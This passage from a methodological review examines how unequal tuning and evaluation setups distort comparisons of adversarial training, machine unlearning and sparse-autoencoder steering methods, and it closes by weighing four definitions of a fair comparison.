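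RobustBench standardizes the evaluation but not the training. Its entries differ in network size, tuning and training data, although the leaderboard marks those that used extra data. A higher rank is therefore good evidence that one trained model is more robust than another under the benchmark's attacks, but weaker evidence that its training method is better.

The image changes that the benchmark allows may also be unrepresentative of real attacks. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack's altered images are so easy to detect at the standard limit that a simple filter would stop nearly all of them. This is a reason to doubt the benchmark's practical relevance, but it doesn't imply that its ranking of classifiers is wrong. Croce and colleagues themselves warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use.

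### Which gains have lasted

Robustness has improved a great deal under the standard evaluation. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyzed 186 RobustBench models, the newest from 2024. The best CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 75.3 percent, about 31 points above Madry and colleagues' model. Robust models are still less accurate than ordinary models on unaltered images. Bunzel could match 41 CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ setting to ordinary models with exactly the same architecture, and their accuracy was 7.9 points lower on average.

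Much of the progress seems to come from additions that would help many training methods. When Croce and colleagues analyzed the leaderboard, the best entries were still variants of the original method with extra data, early stopping and weight averaging (averaging a model's parameters over the course of training). These additions make it hard to tell whether a new loss function is responsible for a high score. In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) had to remove weight averaging and 10 million synthetic training images from DyART, a leading method, to isolate its loss.

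Gains from new losses look smaller when the baseline is strong. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) compares a new loss with a strong version of TRADES on CIFAR-10, using three runs each. The new loss beat TRADES by 1.4 points under a simpler attack and by 0.6 points under AutoAttack. The 0.6-point gain is probably real, since its standard error is about 0.14 points, but it is much smaller than the effect of weight decay.

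Early stopping still affects comparisons. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with several optimizers. With early stopping at the best checkpoint, SGD had a robust accuracy of 45.8 percent and Muon had 43.9. By the end of training, SGD had fallen to 41.7 percent, below Muon, which was almost unchanged at 43.7. Yan and colleagues chose the best checkpoints on a small validation set. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) also selects checkpoints by robust validation accuracy.

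The attack used for validation also matters, especially when adversarial training uses a single attack step to save compute. In an experiment in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a model trained this way fell from 45 to 0.5 percent robust accuracy under a ten-step attack within one pass through the training data. The model still resisted the one-step attack, so a researcher who validated only with that attack would have missed the collapse.

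Even a well-chosen checkpoint may reflect settings that suit only the usual datasets. *SORA* (2026), which introduces a new single-step method, reports that existing fast methods often did poorly on datasets not previously used to test them, including two sets of medical images. Many of these baselines received at least as much tuning time as the new method, according to the paper.

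## Machine unlearning: shared settings and the metric used for tuning

Machine unlearning is meant to remove specific knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Developers want to use it on private records, copyrighted text and hazardous information, such as knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. A method has to make the model forget the target and leave everything else intact. Its ranking therefore depends on how a benchmark combines these two goals and on how well researchers tuned the method.

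### Two goals that conflict

The forget set contains the material to remove, and the retain set contains material the model should keep. In TOFU, a widely used benchmark, researchers fine-tune a model on 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. In the largest version of the task, the model has to forget 20 of the authors, or 400 questions.

The simplest method, gradient ascent, trains the model to have a higher loss on the forget set. The loss has no upper limit, so if training continues for long enough, the model loses other abilities too. Most methods add a term for the retain set:

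L = −γ L_forget + α L_retain

The weights γ and α control the balance between the two goals. Four methods appear in most comparisons:

- **Gradient difference** uses this formula directly, raising the loss on the forget set and lowering it on the retain set.
- **KL minimization** also raises the loss on the forget set, but on the retain set it penalizes predictions that differ from the original model's.
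- **NPO** (negative preference optimization) makes the forget-set answers less likely, with a push that weakens as their probability falls.
- **RMU** (representation misdirection for unlearning) moves the model's internal activations toward a random vector on forget-set text and keeps them close to their original values on retain-set text.

A single hyperparameter, β, can greatly change how strongly NPO unlearns an answer. If r is the answer's current probability divided by its original probability, NPO's gradient is 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ) times that of gradient ascent. At the start r is 1, so the two are equal. Once the probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, NPO's gradient is 89 percent as large as gradient ascent's with β = 0.05, but only 18 percent as large with β = 0.5.

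Having two goals also makes methods hard to rank. In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) found that gradient ascent removed more of the target than NPO, but NPO preserved more of everything else. Which method was better overall depends on how much weight each goal gets.

The training loss is a poor guide for choosing settings. In *UnlearningSoup*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the loss changed steadily in one direction while the balance between forgetting and retention first improved and then got worse. In their example, finding good settings took up to seven rounds of tuning, and the settings did not carry over to other models or datasets.

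### One learning rate for every method

Many benchmarks nevertheless give every method the same settings. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) checked eight earlier benchmarks for models that handle both images and text and found that five did this.

One test of shared settings used LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The score was average performance on the retain set minus average performance on the forget set, measured on examples held out from training. With a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU clearly beat KL minimization, which seemed to have no effect. With a learning rate of 0.00005, KL minimization won by a wide margin.

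No single learning rate would have suited all the methods. On a second model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the best rate found was 0.000002 for gradient ascent and 0.0002, a hundred times higher, for IDK, which trains the model to decline to answer. In one test of IDK on questions about fruit, the three lower rates barely changed the model's knowledge after eight passes through the data.

Sharing settings across unlearning methods is unfair for the same reason that sharing a weight decay was unfair to some pretraining optimizers, but here the mistake could do more harm. A developer relying on the comparison at 0.00001 would reject KL minimization as useless, and one who picked a method that won only because its rivals were mistuned could leave more hazardous knowledge in a model than necessary.

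### Nine methods with separate searches

Chew and colleagues then built GEMMU, a benchmark of 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. They assigned each one entirely to the forget set or the retain set, and used different images and reworded questions for training and testing. For eight of the nine methods, they tried four learning rates, plus a few other values where a method needed them. The ninth removes neurons instead of training, so they varied the share it removed.

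The table gives results for five of the methods. Each score is the average of the six test scores that Chew and colleagues report, which cover three types of question, each with and without an image. SCRUB trains the model to differ from a frozen copy of itself on the forget set and to match the copy on the retain set.

| Method | LLaVA, forget (lower is better) | LLaVA, retain | LLaVA rank | Qwen, forget (lower is better) | Qwen, retain | Qwen rank |
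|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 60.6 | 56.8 | – | 73.0 | 71.5 | – |
| Gradient difference | 1.7 | 62.6 | 1 | 7.6 | 61.2 | 2 |
| SCRUB | 36.6 | 67.8 | 4 | 16.4 | 75.4 | 1 |
| KL minimization | 23.6 | 57.6 | 3 | 70.9 | 71.5 | 7 |
| RMU | 33.3 | 51.2 | 5 | 38.0 | 69.4 | 4 |
| NPO | 44.1 | 44.0 | 9 | 35.7 | 34.5 | 9 |

Gradient difference, one of the oldest and simplest methods, came first on LLaVA and second on Qwen. Part of its score comes from learning instead of forgetting, because it trains directly on the retain-set answers and the test covers the same facts in new words. As a result, some retain scores rose above their original level. When every retain score is capped at its original level, gradient difference stays first on LLaVA and KL minimization moves from third to second.

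KL minimization's fall from third to seventh is weak evidence against it, because the method hardly changed Qwen. Chew and colleagues' search on Qwen selected a learning rate of 0.00002 for KL minimization, the highest value they tried. On LLaVA, where the range went higher, the search selected 0.00005. Six of the eight methods with a learning rate had their best value at the top of the range on Qwen. A separate search for each method is fairer than a shared setting, but these searches were probably too narrow to support the exact ranking.

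The selection rule is another weakness. With only five training images per concept, Chew and colleagues had none to spare for validation, so they chose settings and checkpoints by scores on the training examples. This kept the test data out of the selection, but it may have favored settings that suppress those five images without removing the concept. The same paper shows that scores on training examples can overstate both forgetting and retention.

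Averaging also hides what a method removed. After RMU, Qwen correctly answered only 2.5 percent of multiple-choice questions about pictures of the forgotten concepts, but it still correctly answered 83.9 percent of the text-only versions. RMU had mostly broken the link between the pictures and the knowledge.

### Rankings with and without privacy

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, tuned eight methods separately on TOFU, using a language model with a billion parameters. They scored each method on three things:

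- **Memorization** measures how completely the model has lost the forget-set answers. Higher scores mean more forgetting.
- **Utility** measures how well the model still answers other questions and whether its text is fluent.
- **Privacy** measures how closely the model resembles one that never saw the forget set, when an attacker tries to tell which texts were in the training data.

The overall score is the harmonic mean, which is low if any component is low.

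| Method | Memorization | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Overall without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

SimNPO, a variant of NPO that doesn't use the original model as a reference, ranks first of the eight methods when the score includes privacy and sixth when it doesn't. Gradient difference moves from last to first when privacy is removed. Both rankings use the same trained models, so only the scoring formula differs.

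The formula without privacy has a serious flaw, because it ranks a model that never saw the forget set below six of the eight methods. Dorna and colleagues trained such a model as a reference, since it is what perfect unlearning should produce. It scored 0.99 on utility but only 0.31 on memorization, because a model can guess some answers about an author it has never read about. The harmonic mean of those figures is 0.47. (The paper's table prints 0.58, which includes privacy.) Gradient difference wins under this formula by making the model unnaturally bad at questions about the forget set, which can reveal what the developer removed.

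The appendix also complicates the ranking that includes privacy, because the methods were not tuned for privacy. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by the harmonic mean of memorization and utility, the same formula that ranks gradient difference first. A gentler setting might have given gradient difference a much better privacy score, but this rule would have rejected it for forgetting too little. SimNPO may lead partly because none of the settings tried for it made the model forget very much, so the model stayed close to the reference model.

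Dorna and colleagues tuned only on scores that a real developer could calculate, which excluded the privacy scores. Those require new data from the same source as the forget set, as well as the reference model, which is trained without the forget set. A developer who already had such a model would not need unlearning.

### Is it legitimate to tune on the forget set?

Dorna and colleagues argue that the usual rule against choosing settings on test data need not apply to the forget set. In TOFU the developer knows exactly which material must be removed, so checking it repeatedly before releasing the model is part of the developer's task.

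The argument is convincing for a fixed list of records, and Chew and colleagues accept a similar point for exact strings such as passwords and credit card numbers. The argument is weaker for a concept, because a model that no longer recognizes five photographs of a tower may still recognize a sixth. Dorna and colleagues partly address this problem by testing with reworded questions.

Even for a fixed list, the argument justifies tuning on the forget set but not ranking methods by the score used for tuning, because a method could win by exploiting weaknesses in that score. Dorna and colleagues say the field has no agreed rule about which measures to use for tuning and which to reserve for the final comparison.

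Wang and colleagues suggest making retention roughly equal before comparing forgetting. They average the model's weights from before and after unlearning, using as much of the unlearned model as they can while preserving nearly all of the original retention. They then compare how much of the forget set each method leaves in the model.

Wang and colleagues measure extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete by itself. If the model must be given the first three tokens of a ten-token answer to reproduce the rest exactly, the extraction strength is 0.7. When Llama-2-7B was made to forget a tenth of TOFU, extraction strength fell from 0.83 to 0.10 with gradient difference, 0.28 with KL minimization, 0.37 with NPO and 0.75 with RMU. Older methods could thus beat newer ones once the weight on the retain set had been tuned. On the smaller Phi-1.5, however, NPO led to more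 forgetting than gradient difference or KL minimization.

### Tuning with a cheaper score

Extraction strength takes little compute to calculate but can easily mislead. If the model reproduces a whole answer except for its last token, the score is zero, although almost all the information is still there. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) therefore used a stricter final test. A language model graded answers to several rewordings of each question, with and without other questions and answers in the prompt, and the worst result counted. A weaker test would have made the methods look better than they were, as with attacks on image classifiers. The grader agreed with human labels about 96 percent of the time.

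One round of this evaluation cost about $180 in grading-model fees. On TOFU, Yüce and colleagues ran 50 tuning trials per method on a small model, then 5 more to adjust the learning rate for a larger one. Fifty-five rounds would have cost about $9,900, so they tuned on a substitute score, extraction strength on the retain set minus extraction strength on the forget set, and graded only the chosen models.

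The table compares the two scores for the small model when the forget set is a tenth of TOFU. The graded score is the percentage drop in performance on the forget set minus the percentage drop on the retain set. ATWU, Yüce and colleagues' own method, learns which tokens in an answer carry the information to remove, while FUNDIAL targets the nouns.

| Method | Substitute score | Graded score |
|---|---|---|
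| ATWU | 0.717 | 78.1 |
| FUNDIAL | 0.712 | 35.4 |
| SatImp | 0.704 | 60.7 |
| SimNPO | 0.632 | 33.9 |
| NPO | 0.627 | 54.6 |
| Gradient difference | 0.550 | 24.8 |
| JensUn | 0.537 | 82.8 |

FUNDIAL almost ties with ATWU on the substitute score but gets less than half of ATWU's graded score. JensUn has the lowest substitute score in the table and the highest graded score. But it also made the model's writing very repetitive, and a grader usually preferred the original model's answers, so choosing a method by its graded score alone isn't safe either.

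These disagreements show that the substitute is unreliable for ranking methods. Each search may also have discarded a setting that the grader would have rated higher. That loss is harder to see, and it could be larger for some methods than for others. FUNDIAL, for example, might have a better setting that nobody graded. A longer search wouldn't necessarily help, because it could just find settings that do better on the substitute but not with the grader. Grading several of the leading trials for each method would show how much was lost by tuning on the substitute, but Yüce and colleagues graded only the selected ones.

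Some evidence supports extraction strength. Dorna and colleagues tested twelve measures on 30 models trained with the forget-set information and 30 trained without it. In about 92 percent of pairs containing one model of each kind, extraction strength was higher for the model trained with the information. It also had the best overall result when they accounted for how reliable each measure remained after further training or compression of the model. Yang and colleagues found that extraction strength correlates strongly with a broader quality score, but it is one component of that score, so some correlation is inevitable.

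The savings also depend on what the substitute replaces. On a billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues measured 10.5 minutes for one training run with gradient difference, 2.7 minutes for a full set of automatic measures and 3 seconds for extraction strength alone. Using all the automatic measures would add only about a quarter to the time each trial takes. The financial case for a substitute is strong when it replaces grading by a language model.

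Yüce and colleagues tuned with an imperfect substitute score, but their tuning still changed RMU's standing. On an 8-billion-parameter model, RMU ranked first on the substitute score and third when graded, with 85.9 points against 91.7 for ATWU and 88.3 for JensUn. Yüce and colleagues attribute RMU's poor results in some earlier work to inadequate tuning, especially of the layer where RMU acts. Their search led them to use layer 4 of a Llama 3.1 model, while Wang and colleagues had used layer 21 of Llama-2-7B. The models and scores differ, so the choice of layer may not explain the whole change.

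Reusing tuned settings for a different forget set can also make a comparison unfair. Yüce and colleagues tuned on the largest TOFU task and kept the same settings for the smaller ones. When the small model had to forget only 1 percent of the authors, ATWU's graded score dropped to 29.5, while the score for DPO, which trains the model to prefer a refusal, rose from 31.6 to 72.2. Yüce and colleagues think ATWU had too few examples to learn from. The drop may also have come from using settings chosen for a forget set ten times as large, and a test with only 40 forget-set questions is noisy.

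### The model before unlearning has a seed too

Unlearning involves two sources of random variation: the training of the original model and the unlearning itself. Researchers often repeat only the second. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, measured both by training 75 image classifiers for each task and unlearning each one ten times. With I original models and J unlearning runs for each, the variance of the average score is

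(σ²_train + σ²_unlearn/J) / I

Repeating unlearning from the same original model reduces only the variance due to unlearning. For UNSIR, an image unlearning method, the average variance in forget-set accuracy was 38.6 from training and 22.9 from unlearning. Ten unlearning runs from one original model would therefore give a standard error of 6.4 points, while one run from each of ten original models would give 2.5 points.

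Lanyon and colleagues found the same problem in language models. GEMMU removes knowledge acquired during pretraining, so training new starting models for it isn't practical. Chew and colleagues could still have repeated the unlearning, but they report only one seed. On TOFU, preparing a new starting model with a billion parameters took about ten minutes, so repeating the whole procedure is practical at that size. Yüce and colleagues ran each final evaluation once, which leaves ATWU's 5.8-point lead over RMU uncertain.

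## Steering language models: sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

Steering means changing a language model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute, to change its output. The best-known example is Golden Gate Claude. In this 2024 demonstration, Anthropic amplified features related to the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model kept bringing up the bridge. Anthropic had found those features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and many researchers then adopted SAEs. In January 2025, a benchmark ranked steering with SAEs well below simply asking the model to mention a given concept. Later papers reported much higher SAE scores, partly because they chose better features and partly because they tested different concepts.

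### How a sparse autoencoder steers a model

Let x be the activations at one layer for one token. An SAE is a small network that rewrites x as a much longer list a, then tries to rebuild x from it:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input accurately while keeping most entries of a at zero. Each entry is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. Some features are easy to interpret, such as one that is active mainly on text about hair. Training needs no labeled examples, and researchers usually label the features afterwards by having a language model describe the texts that activate them.

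The decoder is linear, so raising one feature's activation by c moves x̂ by c times that feature's direction. Steering with an SAE therefore amounts to adding a vector. Simpler methods also add a vector but find it in other ways. DiffMean, for example, takes the average activation on text with the concept and subtracts the average on text without it.

The steering strength, c, is a hyperparameter. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives an example in which a hair feature had no effect at low strength, produced a sensible sentence about a girl's messy hair at a higher strength, and made the model repeat "hair" over and over at a still higher one.

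### What AxBench measures

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts, using Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The concepts came from the labels of features in GemmaScope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so each concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it.

The steered model answered ordinary instructions, and another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on three things: whether the concept was present (c), whether the answer followed the instruction (i) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

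3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with a zero on any rating scores zero overall, because as a rating approaches zero, its reciprocal grows without limit and the score approaches zero. In one example from a later study, a model steered toward alcohol correctly gave the French for "good evening" and then warned about drinking. Its answer got 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so it scored 1.5. A model steered toward China was asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and described Beijing. Its answer got 2 for the concept and 1 for fluency but 0 for the instruction, so it scored zero. An ordinary average would have given that answer 1.0, and would have given 1.33 to an unsteered model's answer that never mentioned China but got 2 for both the instruction and fluency.

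For the standard SAE method, Wu and colleagues used the feature whose label supplied the concept. For each concept, they tried 14 steering strengths on ten instructions. They chose the strength using five of the instructions and computed the reported score on the other five. Choosing among 14 strengths based on five answers is noisy, but the noise affected every method with a strength to tune.

These are the scores on the larger model, out of a maximum of 2:

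| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| DiffMean | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE-A | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| Linear probe | 0.108 | 0.099 |

LoReFT, ReFT-r1, LoRA and SAE-A all use labeled examples. LoReFT and ReFT-r1 learn small edits to the model's activations, LoRA fine-tunes the model, and SAE-A picks the SAE feature that best detects the concept.

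The lowest nonzero score is 1, so an average of 0.191 means that at least 81 percent of the SAE-steered answers scored zero. With prompting, more than half of the answers scored above zero.

The comparison with prompting is the strongest evidence against SAEs. DiffMean clearly beat SAEs at layer 20 but led by only 0.018 at layer 31, and SAEs beat the linear probe at both layers. SAE-A, which uses labeled data to find the feature that best detects a concept, steered no better than the standard SAE method.

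### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Arad and colleagues argue that AxBench used the wrong features. A feature can detect a concept in the input without making the model write about it. One feature was strongly active on the word "primary", but amplifying it made the model repeat "school".

To find features that affect the output, they calculate an output score:

1. They project the feature's direction onto the model's vocabulary and list the 20 tokens it favors most.
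2. They amplify the feature while the model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,".
3. They measure how much this raises the probability of the best-placed token on the list, with a weight for its rank.

The "primary" feature scored 0.000005 and the hair feature 0.808. The calculation takes one pass through the model per feature and needs no labeled data, so it adds very little to the tuning budget.

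In Arad and colleagues' run on AxBench, dropping features with an output score below 0.1 raised the SAE score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, which are increases by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, which is roughly right when the filtered scores are compared with the scores that Wu and colleagues published. The rest of that larger gain came from other differences between the two setups.

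The filter also removes concepts from the test. Suppose 400 of 500 concepts score 0.1 and the other 100 score 0.6, for an average of 0.2. Keeping only those 100 raises the average to 0.6, even though steering hasn't improved on any concept. Arad and colleagues compared their filtered scores with the scores AxBench published for the other methods on all 500 concepts. A fairer test would score LoRA and DiffMean on the same filtered concepts.

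*From Input to Output* (2026) handles this better by plotting the score against coverage, the share of concepts kept. It compares the output-score filter with a new filter, in which a language model judges each feature from descriptions of what activates it and how it affects the output. Over the whole curve, the new filter did 30.5 percent better than the output score and 23.2 percent better than no filter, which implies that filtering by output score was about 6 percent worse than not filtering. This result comes from the 2-billion-parameter model, so it doesn't directly contradict the gains on the larger one, but it makes the output score look less dependable.

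### The 2026 reply

In May 2026, another group argued in a reply to AxBench that SAEs can steer about as well as LoRA when researchers use supervision to choose and label the features.

The labels came from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". The researchers looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on the rest. They measured the match with a version of the F1 score that treats every tag as if it appeared on one post in a thousand:

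F1 = 2 TPR / (2 TPR + 999 FPR + FNR)

TPR is the share of tagged posts on which the feature is active, FNR is the share on which it isn't, and FPR is the share of untagged posts on which it is active. A feature active on 80 percent of tagged posts scores 0.57 if it is also active on 0.1 percent of untagged posts, and 0.14 if it is active on 1 percent. The rule therefore strongly favors features that are rarely active on untagged posts. The researchers also set a threshold of 50 posts per tag and required a minimum output score.

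They steered the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model at layers 17 and 32 and scored the answers with AxBench's three ratings. For each pair of feature and label, they used some of the 20 instructions to choose the steering strength and the rest to calculate the score. AxBench had also chosen a strength for each concept, so this wasn't a new advantage for SAEs, though using 20 instructions instead of ten should make the choice more reliable.

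SAE steering generally did better than in AxBench, and on several forums it matched LoRA's published scores of 0.602 and 0.580. The reply shows its own scores in charts instead of tables. Prompting still scored higher overall, but SAEs nearly matched it on the concept rating alone, so most of the gap must come from SAE answers that were less fluent or followed the instruction less well.

Two checks support the conclusion that the selection helped. The researchers tested 100 randomly chosen GemmaScope features with their public labels and got scores close to AxBench's, so a more lenient evaluation doesn't explain the improvement. They also tested their selected features with the original public labels instead of the new ones, and these features still did better than random ones. Removing the output-score requirement made only a modest difference.

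The method did not carry over to Llama-3.1-8B, which the researchers could not steer well with a different public collection of SAEs.

### Did the baselines get the same help?

The reply reran prompting on the new Stack Exchange concepts but did not retrain or retune LoRA for them. Instead, it used LoRA's published AxBench scores, which came from layers 20 and 31. The "on par with LoRA" claim is therefore based on scores for two methods tested on different concepts.

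The new concepts were probably easier, since prompting also scored clearly higher on them than on the public GemmaScope labels, even though it has no strength to tune and no features to select. The researchers suggest that the model understood the simpler labels better. Simpler labels might well have helped LoRA too, in which case SAEs would still be behind it.

The two studies also chose their concepts differently. In AxBench, each method had to steer toward all 500 concepts, including those whose SAE feature worked badly. The reply started from many candidate pairs of feature and tag and kept those that matched well. This selection is reasonable for testing what a good SAE feature can do, but it gives a poor estimate of how well SAEs would steer toward a concept someone else picked.

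The SAE budget included supervision that a count of steering strengths per feature would leave out. The tagged posts were labeled data, and the researchers adjusted the selection settings by hand over several rounds to try to raise the concept rating. They kept layer 17 and four of the forums out of the tuning, which guards against settings that suit only the data used to choose them but can't correct for a baseline that received no new tuning.

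LoRA also used labeled examples in AxBench, so supervision alone doesn't make the comparison unfair. But using labels weakens one of the main arguments for SAEs, that they don't need any. Christopher Potts, one of the researchers behind AxBench, argues in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a set of notes to a satirical song about the dispute, that SAE research had already become partly supervised. He says that researchers who don't find the features they expect change the setup and train again, and that some choose training data to suit a particular task. Potts has a stake in the dispute, but the reply's procedure fits his description.

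Researchers could run a direct test by training LoRA and DiffMean on the same tagged posts, giving each method the same 20 instructions for tuning and scoring, and reporting results both for all tags and for only those with a good SAE feature.

### Whether SAE steering works and whether it is worth the cost

The later papers give reasonably good evidence that SAEs can steer. On the larger Gemma model, with well-chosen features, they steer much better than AxBench's original scores suggested. They failed on Llama, so how well they steer depends on the model, the SAEs or both.

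For a given budget, the evidence still favors other methods over SAEs. Prompting needs no training and scored about twice as high as the filtered SAEs. The supervised methods have also improved since January 2025. On the leaderboard in Stanford NLP's *AxBench* code repository, RePS, a method trained on preferences between answers, scored 0.892 and 0.624 on the larger model's two layers. The filtered SAEs scored 0.546 and 0.470.

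The leaderboard's averages are not always comparable, because not every method was tested on both models and all four layers. HyperSteer, which uses a second network to generate steering vectors from a description of the concept, ranks first with 0.917, ahead of prompting with 0.894. But HyperSteer has results for only two of the four layers, and prompting averaged 0.903 on those two, so the methods are almost tied. ReFT-r1 leads the filtered SAEs by 0.543 to 0.508 on the leaderboard, but by only 0.516 to 0.508 on the layers where both have scores.

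Training costs also differ greatly. Potts estimates that reproducing the GemmaScope SAEs would take about 175,000 hours on specialized chips and cost $210,000 to $350,000, not counting storage or running Gemma itself. Stanford NLP puts the cost of generating AxBench-style training data at less than one cent per concept, or under $160 for 16,000 concepts. That figure excludes the cost of training, but Potts expects that thousands or even millions of tiny supervised models would often be cheaper than one large SAE.

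The $210,000 is already spent, though, and anyone who wants to steer Gemma today can download the SAEs for free. The estimate also covers the whole collection, which researchers use for many purposes besides steering. The full cost matters most to a developer whose new model has no SAEs yet.

Such a developer should also ask how much the training adds. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with versions in which the feature directions or activation patterns stay random or close to their random starting values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of whether a few features can identify a concept. They scored 0.79 against 0.85 on reconstructing the activations, a larger gap. None of these tests measures steering, so the results can't show that random directions would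 steer as well. The results do suggest that good scores on the usual SAE tests are weak evidence that the compute-intensive part of the training is worthwhile.

SAEs may still be useful when nobody knows in advance which concept to look for, since DiffMean and LoRA need examples of it. AxBench can't measure that advantage because it gives every method the concept at the start. The reply similarly describes steering as a kind of controlled damage that makes a model less useful in production, and argues that steering is more useful for checking whether a feature's label is right.

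## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table lists what was unequal in each comparison and what happened when researchers reran it on fairer or at least different terms.

| Comparison | What was unequal | What the rerun found |
|---|---|---|
| Adam and SGD, CIFAR-10 images | Search space (Adam's ε fixed) | Tie |
| Adam and momentum, CIFAR-100 images | Search space (only the learning rate tuned) | Reversal |
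| Adam and SGD, paraphrase detection | Search space (SGD's momentum left at zero) | Adam's lead intact |
| New pretraining optimizers and AdamW | Copied baseline settings | Smaller lead |
| New metric-learning losses and the contrastive loss | Weak copied baselines, different networks, selection on test data | Tie on birds, smaller lead on cars and products |
| Domain generalization methods and ordinary training | Selection rule | Tie |
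| PPO and TRPO | Code details missing from the baseline | Smaller lead on two tasks, reversal on a third |
| CURL and DER, Atari games | Choice of checkpoint, few seeds | Reversal |
| LoRA variants and plain LoRA | Shared learning rate | Near tie |
| Mixed-policy and two-stage training | Faulty baseline software | Reversal in mathematics |
| TRADES and standard adversarial training | Stopping point, then weight decay | Reversal, then TRADES ahead again |
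| RMU and KL minimization, unlearning | Shared learning rate | Reversal at a higher shared rate |
| Prompting and sparse autoencoders | Feature selection, supervision | Smaller lead for prompting |

The unequal treatment usually hurt the older method, as one would expect when the developers of a new method also run the baseline. But restrictive setups also hurt Adam and sparse autoencoders, which were the newer methods in their comparisons.

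The way in which a comparison was unequal doesn't predict the result of rerunning it. The first three rows all involve restricted search spaces, but one rerun produced a tie, one reversed the ranking, and one left the original winner ahead. Finding a flaw in a comparison is therefore a reason to rerun it, since the flaw alone doesn't show that the losing method was better.

More tuning would have helped in the cases where the search space was too narrow or a shared setting suited one method, but it couldn't have fixed faulty software or a biased rule for choosing checkpoints.

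### Four definitions of a fair comparison

Researchers who agree that both methods deserve equal treatment can still disagree about what should be equal.

One option is to give each method the same number of trials. Teja S and colleagues make the best case for this. Most users can run only a limited number of trials, so a method that does well after a few is more useful than one that needs a long search to do slightly better. The number of trials also doesn't depend on hardware. But counting trials is misleading when one method takes 20 times as long to train as another. It also leaves out any work done beforehand to narrow the search range.

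Giving every method the same total compute accounts for differences in training time. Users pay for compute, so a method that trains quickly should get more trials for the same money. But slow methods then get a less thorough search. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark for biomedical data in tables, gives every model the same time limit but warns that the searches are "not equally exhaustive", because models differ in how much compute they need to train, how many runs fail and how many settings are available. It also reports how many settings each model tried. A comparison at equal compute would mislead a hospital that plans to tune one model and use it for years, since the cost of tuning would hardly matter.

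A third approach is to tune each method until the gains stop. Choi and colleagues want comparisons to inform a careful practitioner who can vary every setting of an optimizer. If both methods have reached their best, poor tuning can't explain the difference between them. This is the right standard for a scientific claim about what a method can do, but it misleads someone who can run only five trials. It is also hard to know when the gains have stopped. Scores may level off because the search range is too narrow, and Omi and colleagues found that they can level off before the ranking settles.

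Finally, researchers can run both methods with their recommended defaults. Schmidt and colleagues included a single untuned run in their benchmark because an optimizer that works this way saves its users a great deal of computation. Defaults also leave fewer choices to the person running the comparison. However, if the developers of a new method chose its defaults using the benchmark's own tasks, the method's budget leaves out the long search they did beforehand. The comparison would then mislead anyone with a different kind of task.

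### One pair of methods under all four

Consider two invented methods, X and Y. A trial of X takes one hour and a trial of Y takes five. With default settings, X scores 72 and Y scores 68. Each random trial of X has a 10 percent chance of finding a setting that scores 80, and each trial of Y has a 20 percent chance of finding one that scores 82. All other trials score the same as the defaults. After n trials, the expected best scores are

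X: 80 − 8 × 0.9ⁿ

Y: 82 − 14 × 0.8ⁿ

| Definition of fair | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten trials each | 77.2 | 80.5 | Y |
| Twenty hours each | 79.0 | 76.3 | X |
| Tuning until gains stop | 80 | 82 | Y |
| Defaults | 72 | 68 | X |

The size of the budget matters here too. Under equal compute, for example, X leads only until the budget reaches 45 hours.

The stopping rule can also fail. Suppose a researcher stops after five trials in a row without improvement. The search for X would end at 72 about 59 percent of the time, and the search for Y would end at 68 about 33 percent of the time. In both cases the researcher would wrongly believe the method had reached its best result.

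Each of the four winners is the right choice for some user. Readers can work out which one suits them if a paper publishes the default score, along with the score and running time of every trial.

### How much scores vary from run to run

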